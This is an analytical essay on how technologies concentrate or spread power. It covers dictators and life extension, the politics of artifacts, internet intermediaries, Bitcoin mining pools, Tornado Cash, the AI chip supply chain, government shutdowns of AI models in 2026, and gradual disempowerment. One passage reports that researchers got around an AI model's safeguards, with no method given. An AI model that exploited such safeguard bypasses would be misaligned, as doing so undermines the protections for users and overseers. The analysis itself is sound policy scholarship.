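Life extension could also allow one person to rule indefinitely. So far, death has limited how long any dictator could rule. When a dictator dies, allies, relatives and institutions have to divide the power or agree on a successor, and policy often changes. Stalin's death in 1953 led to the release of many prisoners, and Mao's in 1976 opened the way to market reforms.

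However, dictators lose power to coups more often than to old age. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths, and found that insiders overthrew about two-thirds of them in coups. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that their regimes nearly always survived them.

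Ending death from old age would matter far more to a ruler who was already almost impossible to overthrow. Suppose a ruler who never ages has a 5% chance each year of losing power to a coup, a revolt or an assassin. The chance of ruling for 50 years is then about 8%, and for 100 years about 0.6%. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, the chance of ruling for a century would be 61%.

Life extension could also raise or lower the yearly risk. Ambitious subordinates can now wait for an old ruler to die, and they would have more reason to plot against one who might live for centuries. But a ruler who controlled the supply of the treatment could give it only to loyal officials, who would then depend on the ruler for their lives as well as their jobs. They would be less dependent if they could buy the treatment abroad or needed only a single dose.

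The same applies in a milder form to companies and fortunes. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can control a company for life, and many countries tax large estates when the owner dies. If founders stopped dying, they would keep control of those companies, and those taxes would raise very little.

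## Why decentralised networks became concentrated again

Hughes and the libertarian transhumanists disagree about who should control a technology once it exists. Some historians and political theorists think the choice of technology partly determines who controls it. If so, some inventions might weaken states and large companies whatever anyone intends. The internet and Bitcoin are good tests of this idea because many of their builders wanted to do without a central authority.

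### Whether a technology can favour one kind of rule

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the historian Lewis Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small in scale and stays under the control of the farmer or craftsman who uses it. Authoritarian technics began when the first kings organised thousands of people into armies of workers and soldiers. It produced enormous construction works, but it failed when the chain of command was broken, and it depended on people who might disobey. Mumford thought automation was removing that last weakness. The public would accept the system in return for a "magnificent bribe", a generous supply of food, transport and entertainment for anyone who wanted only what the system provided. He meant this as a warning rather than a prediction.

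Mumford classed computers with nuclear bombs and space rockets. Twenty years later, people had computers on their own desks and could run whatever they liked on them, so the kind of machine can't be the only thing that matters.

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) made the idea more precise by separating two claims. The first is that people can settle a dispute through the design of a machine. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could operate them, so McCormick could replace the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had destroyed the union. Machines can also have such effects without anyone intending them. The mechanical tomato harvester cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms,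 and the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

The other claim is that some technologies need a particular kind of rule. Winner's clearest example is the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that any government has to keep it under a strict chain of command. In a weaker version of the claim, a technology suits a kind of rule but doesn't require it, as supporters of solar power said solar panels suited local democracy. Winner also asks whether the rule has to extend beyond the people who operate the technology. A democracy can keep its bombs under military discipline without governing the rest of society that way, but he feared that guarding plutonium from thieves would lead to wiretapping and other surveillance of ordinary citizens.

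The usual objection is that ownership and use matter more than the object, and Winner's most famous example turned out to support this. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses to keep poor and black people away from the beach. Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that American parkways excluded buses anyway and that people could reach the beaches by other routes. The evidence for Moses's motive came from two interviews given decades later. McCormick's machines are a better example, but even they broke the union only because McCormick owned the factory. A workers' cooperative could have bought the same machines without that result.

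### The early internet and the Yahoo case

In February 1996 President Clinton signed a law that made indecent language online a crime. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He wrote that legal ideas such as property and identity were based on matter, and that cyberspace contained none. The following year the Supreme Court struck down the law's main restrictions on indecency, so one branch of government protected online speech from the other two.

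Barlow had better reasons for confidence than his tone suggests. *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (Benkler, 2016) explains why the early internet was hard to control. Its basic protocol carried data for any application and gave nobody a point at which to exclude a user. More than 5,000 American companies offered access, because doing so took little more than modems and a telephone line. Personal computers ran software from any source. In March 2000 two AOL employees released a file-sharing program called Gnutella, and the company tried to withdraw it within a day. But the two had published the source code under a licence that let anyone copy and change it, and other programmers continued the work without them.

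In the same year, a French court tested Barlow's claim about enforcement. Two French groups sued Yahoo because its American auction site displayed Nazi memorabilia to people in France, which French law prohibits. Yahoo replied that it couldn't tell where its visitors were. Experts advised the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors from their network addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked their nationality. The judge ordered the company to block French visitors or pay 100,000 francs a day. The court could reach the assets of Yahoo's French subsidiary, and in January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions altogether.

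The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu begin *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) with Yahoo's dispute with a French court. They argue that a government seldom needs to reach a foreign publisher, because it can put pressure on local intermediaries such as access providers, banks and search engines. China does this on the largest scale. It filters traffic at the few gateways that connect the country to the rest of the world, and holds domestic companies responsible for what their users post. Yahoo had resisted the French court, but it later gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison.

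Barlow accepted that governments would still rule people's bodies. He doesn't seem to have noticed how big a concession this was, since any company that runs part of the internet has staff, cables and bank accounts in some country.

### Fewer companies to put pressure on

Governments found this easier as the intermediaries became larger and fewer. Economies of scale are part of the reason for this concentration. Laying fibre to every home is so expensive that a second company rarely finds it worthwhile. Cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage, can spread the cost of data centres and security engineers over millions of customers. Network effects also favour large companies, because a service becomes more useful to each person as others join. People may stay on an old social network even when a new one is better, because their friends haven't moved.

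Smartphones then gave two companies control over which software most people use. Benkler cites 2014 figures that put apps at 88% of internet use on handheld devices. In February of that year Apple rejected a game that mocked the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Apple could keep a program off ordinary iPhones before anyone had used it, whereas AOL had failed to recall Gnutella after a single day. Android users can install software from outside Google's store, though Benkler notes that few seem to change the default settings that discourage it.

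Cloud storage allows a company to take back what it has sold. In 2009 Amazon deleted *1984* and another George Orwell novel from its customers' Kindles because the firm that had uploaded the books did not have the rights. A bookshop that made the same mistake with paper copies would have had to ask for them back. Storing many people's data together also makes it easier to spy on them. The US National Security Agency broke into the cloud systems of Google and Yahoo and collected millions of records, which would have been far harder if people had kept their email on their own computers.

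### How power moves to the scarce layer

A chokepoint is a stage of production or distribution controlled by so few organisations that they can control the rest. An online service depends on several stages, or layers, including cables, hosting, an app store and a way to take payments. It needs all of them, so having many providers at one layer doesn't make up for having few at another.

Suppose each provider has a 50% chance of refusing a controversial app and decides independently. With ten hosting companies, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.1%. With two app stores, the chance that both refuse is 25%, however many hosting companies there are. Real refusals are also seldom independent. If the same court order binds all ten hosting companies, having ten makes refusal no less likely than having one.

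Openness at one layer can create scarcity at the next. When anyone can publish, readers need search engines to find things, and the engine with the most users has the most data on what readers want. Open email also lets in spam, which makes a good filter valuable. The same pattern appears in AI, where anyone can copy an open-weight model but few have the chips to serve it to millions of people.

| System | What is open | Who can still block people | How people get around them |
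|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Anyone can write one | Apple and Google | Use a website instead |
| Email | Anyone can run a server | Large mailbox companies, through their filters | Change provider |
| Bitcoin | Anyone can keep a copy of the record | Mining pools, exchanges | Change pool, trade in person |
| Tornado Cash | Anyone can use the program | Websites and companies that connect users to it | Run the connecting software at home |

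A large market share gives a company less power if people can easily go elsewhere. The last column therefore matters as much as the one before it, as the example of Bitcoin shows.

### Who keeps Bitcoin's records

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of its public record of payments, the blockchain. Miners use computers to compete for the right to add new blocks of payments to this record. About every ten minutes one of them wins and receives a reward in bitcoins. Each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Anyone with more than half of the total computing power could block other people's payments or reverse their own recent ones. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, expected mining to be so widely dispersed that this would be very difficult.

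The economics of mining encourage concentration. A miner with a millionth of the world's mining power would win a block once every 19 years on average. Most miners therefore join pools, which combine their computers and divide the rewards, so that members receive a small but steady income.

Large miners also benefit more than one might expect from slightly cheaper electricity or machines. If every miner chooses the size that earns it the most, and its cost per unit of computing power stays constant, then

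miner's share of the total = 1 − (its cost per unit ÷ revenue per unit)

A miner whose costs are 20% below its revenue ends up with 20% of all mining power, so five such miners would fill the market. A small miner that pays household electricity prices may stay out because its costs would exceed its revenue. In practice, cheap power is limited at any one site, so there is room for more than five miners.

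Outsiders can easily see how large Bitcoin mining pools are, but not who belongs to them. Makarov and Schoar (2022), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, traced the payments that pools made to their members, using a separate algorithm for each pool, and took payment size as a measure of computing power. The top 10% of miners had 90% of the capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, had close to half. The number of miners needed to reach half rose to 250 at the beginning of 2018, after a steep rise in Bitcoin's price, and had fallen to between 55 and 60 by the end of 2020. Small miners join when the price is high and leave when it drops, so an attack becomes easier after a crash.

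These figures may understate the concentration. About half of the capacity belonged to miners whose rewards went straight to addresses at cryptocurrency exchanges. Makarov and Schoar had to count each of those addresses as a separate miner, even though one owner might have had several.

About 70% of mining capacity was in China from 2017 on, according to an estimate based on the exchanges where miners sold their coins. In April 2021 the Chinese authorities cut off electricity in Xinjiang for a weekend after a coal-mining accident, and the world's coin-mining capacity dropped by more than 35%.

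Later that year the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining altogether. Worldwide mining capacity fell by about half within weeks, then recovered by around the end of the year as miners moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Payments continued because the software makes blocks easier to win when fewer computers compete. China had been in a better position than any other country to control Bitcoin, but it lost most of that advantage when it forced the miners out.

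Mining pools similarly depend on their members. In 2014, GHash.io briefly reached about half of all mining capacity, and many of its members left. In 2024 and 2025, Foundry USA and AntPool together often won about half of the blocks. This is less worrying than 50 owners having half of the machines, because miners can change pools in minutes, while nobody can quickly replace a warehouse full of specialised computers.

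Exchanges give governments another way to regulate Bitcoin, because they need bank accounts and usually licences. Makarov and Schoar link 75% of Bitcoin's real trading volume since 2015 to exchanges and similar businesses. But criminals can hide where their money came from before it reaches an exchange. Between 2020 and June 2021, the American exchange Coinbase received only 126 bitcoins directly from Hydra Market, an illegal online marketplace, but 218,000 through accounts that had dealt with Hydra. Much of that money may have been legitimate, which makes the rest hard to stop. A government could require a monitoring company to approve every payment, but Bitcoin would then depend on the kind of trusted middleman that Nakamoto wanted to avoid.

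### Software that nobody runs

Tornado Cash is harder for governments to control. It is a set of programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs software as well as recording payments. People deposit a fixed sum and later withdraw the same sum to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main programs, so even they could no longer switch them off.

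The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Its programs kept running, but within days GitHub, a website for sharing code, removed the project, companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked access to it, and the issuer of a digital dollar froze the coins at the sanctioned addresses. By November, nearly 80% of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out payments to or from those addresses. Users could still get these payments through by waiting for one of the other blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if one in five was open to everybody, the average wait was a minute.

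Two years later an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, reasoning that nobody can own or control a program that can't be changed. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors have had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison in 2024. The judge called Tornado Cash "a tool intended for criminals" by its nature and design, the kind of claim Winner made about the atomic bomb. The Treasury has since taken a milder view, acknowledging to Congress in March 2026 that such services can have a legitimate use in protecting financial privacy, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

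In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, and prosecutors have asked to retry him on both in October 2026, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. In April the judge heard Storm's motion to overturn the conviction. Storm says that he only wrote software. The prosecutors reply that he also maintained it and collected millions in fees while knowing that criminals were using it. Although the program had no operator, it had still needed a company, which in turn had needed a bank. To show that the case belonged in New York, the prosecutors pointed to investors in the city and to a cloud service that had an account at a Manhattan bank, as Protos' *Judge can't decide if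 Roman Storm should be acquitted* explains.

An ordinary mixing service is much easier to prosecute. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran one himself.

Decentralisation can also remove the promises and statements between people that some existing laws depend on. In November 2026 a judge acquitted two brothers who had obtained about $25 million from automated traders by exploiting a flaw in software used with Ethereum. The law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that wire fraud requires a false statement, and prosecutors had failed to show that the brothers made one. Ethereum's users rely on code and penalties rather than on promises to one another. But the police easily found the brothers, and Congress could still outlaw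 what they did.

On this evidence, a state can't reliably stop such a program once it is running, but it can make it inconvenient to use and frighten people out of writing the next one. After Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, but a developer deciding whether to publish something similar will also notice that Storm was still facing prison.

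### What stayed decentralised

Email has lasted as an open system because nobody owns its standards and its network effects benefit every provider. A customer of a new email provider can write to everyone with an email address from the first day, whereas a new social network starts with no users. Google still has considerable power over email. Since February 2024 it has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove where the messages come from. But Google can't demand too much of its own users, because they can switch providers and still write to the same people.

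Encryption has stayed widely available because using it takes little computation and breaking it takes an enormous amount. Once the software is on a phone, no company has to approve each message. Benkler therefore recommends strong encryption, switched on by default and controlled by the user, as a defence against governments, companies and thieves. It depends on mathematics that could fail, as the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 have shown. It also depends on companies willing to offer it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage, after the British government demanded access. Those users could still encrypt their own files before uploading them, but few people do.

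Open-source software stays decentralised because its licence lets anyone take the code and start a rival version. This saved Gnutella from AOL, but it doesn't help when the scarce resource isn't code. Netflix wanted web browsers to include technology that stops viewers from copying films. Mozilla had long opposed this, but gave in by May 2014 because it expected its open-source browser, Firefox, to lose users to browsers that could play Netflix. Anyone could make a version of Firefox without the copy protection, but Netflix still controlled access to the films.

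Benkler thought governments might eventually have to open the app stores by law if competition failed to. The European Union did so in 2024, when its Digital Markets Act forced Apple to let iPhone owners in member countries install apps from other companies' stores. Programmers had been trying to get around Apple's restrictions since 2007, but Apple gave them up only when forced to by a public authority that could impose enormous fines.

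## Where AI production is concentrated and how governments use it

The European Union opened up the iPhone by threatening one company, Apple, with fines. Governments can put similar pressure on AI companies at several points, because a frontier model depends on chipmaking machines, chip factories and data centres, each supplied by only a few companies.

### From lithography to chatbots

An AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML doesn't ship EUV machines to China, though Chinese factories can still buy some of its less advanced equipment. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026.

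Foundries then make the chips that other companies design. TSMC, in Taiwan, took 75% of this market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73% in the previous two quarters, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6.4%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, came third. These shares cover chips for phones, cars and much else, but TSMC also makes nearly all the leading American AI chips. Its rivals Intel and Samsung both had newest-generation chips on the market months before TSMC expected to, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). SMIC is much further behind. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, against 90% at TSMC.

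The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. In 2025 this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limited the supply of AI chips more than the processors themselves did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory is also Huawei's main problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by the Russian site ServerNews.

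Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that these five would spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance in China. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be supercomputing powers, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that they now play marginal roles.

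Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (the 2022 Nvidia chip usually used as the unit for such comparisons), draws 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. China has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity as Huawei's, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

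The 7% can be exceeded, however. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a report that Z.ai, which the US government has blacklisted, has built a far larger site with only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If the full gigawatt matched Horinger's computing power per megawatt, the site would have the computing power of nearly 480,000 H100s, or about 40% of Colossus 2's today.

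The companies that train frontier models are not always the ones that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies their main suppliers:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
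| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

SpaceX has since begun renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so some developers now depend on a direct competitor for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out more AI computing than anyone else, also sell access to other developers' models alongside their own.

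### Why hardware gives governments a handle

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large numbers of AI chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. The chips are easy to detect and count, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies can make them. A government can therefore use hardware to see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets the means to develop it, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

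Epoch AI's researchers made the Horinger estimate without access to the site. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and from that how much power the chips could draw. They used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside, and checked the result against the capacity of the substation and the backup generators. But satellite images can't show outsiders what the chips are calculating. Even after Epoch AI expanded its map of data centres to 86 sites, the map covered only about 44% of the world's AI compute.

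Better training methods weaken this form of control over time. Suppose a government monitors every cluster of 30,000 or more chips because training a dangerous model takes that many. If researchers cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, 370 chips will be enough after four years. But the leading developers will use the same methods on their full clusters, so a government that controls large sites can still influence the most advanced models after it has lost control of older capabilities.

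Smuggling is harder to measure, and Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so the chips don't have to cross a border. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's total access to AI compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews reports that foreign cloud services account for 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total, so they would provide over 40% of the growth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce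 its existing controls unless cloud companies are required to check who their customers are.

The US government has also loosened its export controls. Since January it has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. The Chinese government has reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, which would weaken any US threat to stop selling.

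All this concerns training, which needs thousands of closely connected chips. Inference, which means running a finished model, can happen at many small, unconnected sites. Once a model's weights are public, a government that could inspect every large training site would still miss much of what people do with the model.

### The American interventions of 2026

In June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models within hours. President Trump had come to office promising to repeal Joe Biden's much more modest AI rules. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking abilities in hacking and cyberdefence. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing such models. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), developers would give the government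 access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing legal power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models that evening for everyone, including Americans.

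The department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests another motive, because the government had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March. Without a public explanation of the threat, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

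On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic got its models back on 1 July, after 19 days. In return it agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It can offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

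*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House showed a draft of the framework to the leading AI companies in July. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, finds it unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies can also share their models with foreign governments.

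Conner makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after the order against Anthropic every developer knew what might happen if it refused. Conner, whose think tank often criticizes Trump, warns that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or hold back a company while its competitor went ahead, though he doesn't claim that either has happened. De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review models before release, but proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only its test methods secret, as it long did with encryption exports.

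The order took effect so quickly because both models ran only on computers that Anthropic owned or rented. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the program kept running, and the Commerce Department would have faced the same difficulty if Anthropic had published the models' weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

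By December, members of Congress had proposed three ways to give these powers a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Requires approval before every release of an advanced model |
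| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Lets the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow; makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties |

None of them would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from the summer, when the package that included the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state rules on how companies build models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

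The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on whether one developer can get far ahead of the others. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, and so interrupt the loop in which AI improves AI. The act would give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, in which time a leading developer could complete three to six training runs.

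### China's open-weight policy

The Chinese government has encouraged companies to give their models away. The State Council, China's cabinet, backed open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but a Chinese company needs the state's permission to build a popular service on them. Since 2023, the state has held companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public responsible for what the chatbots write, and has required many of them to pass a security assessment and register their models.

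Open release also suits a country that is short of chips. An American company that sells access to a closed model has to provide the computing for every customer, whereas a Chinese company that publishes its weights can leave much of the computing to users, who often run the model on American chips. Open release has brought the Chinese models many users. Heffernan notes that they frequently lead by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips have started to run popular models too, so the models may help create a market for the chips.

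The policy has a drawback for Beijing, which can't recall a model from foreign users as Washington did with Fable 5. After June 2026, those users may see this as an advantage. RANE thinks American companies could lose foreign markets to Chinese rivals because of Washington's restrictions. But Beijing could still tell a handful of companies to stop publishing models, which would leave foreign users with increasingly outdated ones.

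### Who depends on whom

Developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia, which relies on TSMC, which relies on ASML. The governments of the countries where these companies are based could in principle cut off supply at any of these steps, but some cutoffs would take effect much sooner than others.

| What someone cuts off | Who could order it | When the user feels it |
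|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands, often under American pressure | After years, or sooner if repairs stop as well |
| New AI chips | The United States or Taiwan | Over months and years, since old chips keep working |
| Rented computing | The cloud company's government or the data centre's host country | The same day |
| A closed model | The developer or its government | Within hours |
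| The next open-weight model | The developer or its government | When the current one becomes outdated |

A ban on new chips therefore works mainly by making its target fall behind developers that can still get them. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A developer that had as much compute as OpenAI at the start of 2024 and got no new chips would have had about a quarter as much as OpenAI after one year and about a seventeenth after two.

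Governments also depend on AI producers, which limits what they can do. The United States can deny chips to China only as long as factories in Taiwan keep making them, which gives it a strong interest in Taiwan's safety. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres and equipment reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, so a long shutdown of the industry would hurt the economy. The Pentagon buys AI for its classified systems from the same few developers that the Commerce Department might want to restrain.

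The companies also need outside funding. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by the five largest data-centre owners to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to rely more on savings, lenders and investors.

### Whether companies are becoming sovereign

Some critics expect technology companies to escape state control altogether. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, calls AI a "mechanism of corporate sovereignty". Davis uses "the Singularity" more narrowly than Good or Vinge did, to mean the complete merger of human minds with technology. He regards it as a billionaires' dream of immortality, which makes AI development look inevitable and so hides the choices companies make.

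Davis builds on the geographer Joshua Barkan, who argues that states create corporations by law and give them many of the rights of citizens without the same duties. Corporate and state power thus share an origin but often conflict. Davis defines sovereignty as the authority to make the final decision, and argues that as people come to depend on a few companies' networks for work, news and friendship, those companies gain the wealth and control to claim that authority. He mentions Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands beyond any government's territory, Larry Page's funding of research on private city-states, and Google barges that could stay in international waters for years.

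The barges are a poor example because Google had planned them as floating showrooms, and it dropped the project after the US Coast Guard raised concerns about fire safety. Frontier AI has also made its developers easier for a state to control, because they depend on data centres that can use as much power as a city and that need land, permits and a grid connection. Such data centres are harder to move abroad than a software company with a few hundred staff.

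By Davis's own test, the events of June 2026 went against the companies. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it the same evening. OpenAI disliked the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but accepted them after only a request. Anthropic did go to court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but as a litigant subject to American law.

Davis has a better case about who writes the rules. The AI companies could comment on the draft framework in July, while voters and most of Congress have never seen it. It also doesn't follow that every state can compel these companies. Most countries find it hard to tell American corporate power from American state power. On 12 June, people all over the world lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute between one company and one government, and their own governments had no say in it.

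### What companies promise and what they release

Leading developers say they want to spread superintelligence widely. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring it to everyone to use for their own goals. He said others in the industry wanted instead to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. A month earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

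Their companies have mostly given people access to their models while keeping control of them. Zuckerberg's letter warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open, and Meta later withheld the weights of Muse Spark. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, but not its best one. Anthropic has never published the weights of any Claude model. The companies have a serious reason for caution, since nobody can withdraw published weights if a dangerous ability is discovered later. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to superintelligence, so anyone who accepts it should expect the weights of a superintelligent model to stay private.

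Chatbot access is still valuable to people who could never afford to train a model, but it gives each of them very little computing power. OpenAI has about a billion users, and roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to serving them, while the company's own researchers had the other half. On the December 2025 estimate, the users' half comes to one H100-equivalent for about every 1,100 users. The developer and the government also decide which models users can have. In July 2026 anyone with an account could use Fable 5 again, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

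## How automation changes what rulers need from people

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 worked because people at Anthropic carried it out. Rulers have always depended on others in this way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need to know what millions of people are making, wanting and planning. Both needs limit what rulers can do, and AI could weaken both. If it did, power would become more concentrated within a country, even if dozens of firms had built the AI and no country dominated the others.

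### Slow erosion

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and planned for the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats such refusals as one case of a much more general dependence on people. It argues that states and economies have served people fairly well mostly because neither could run without them.

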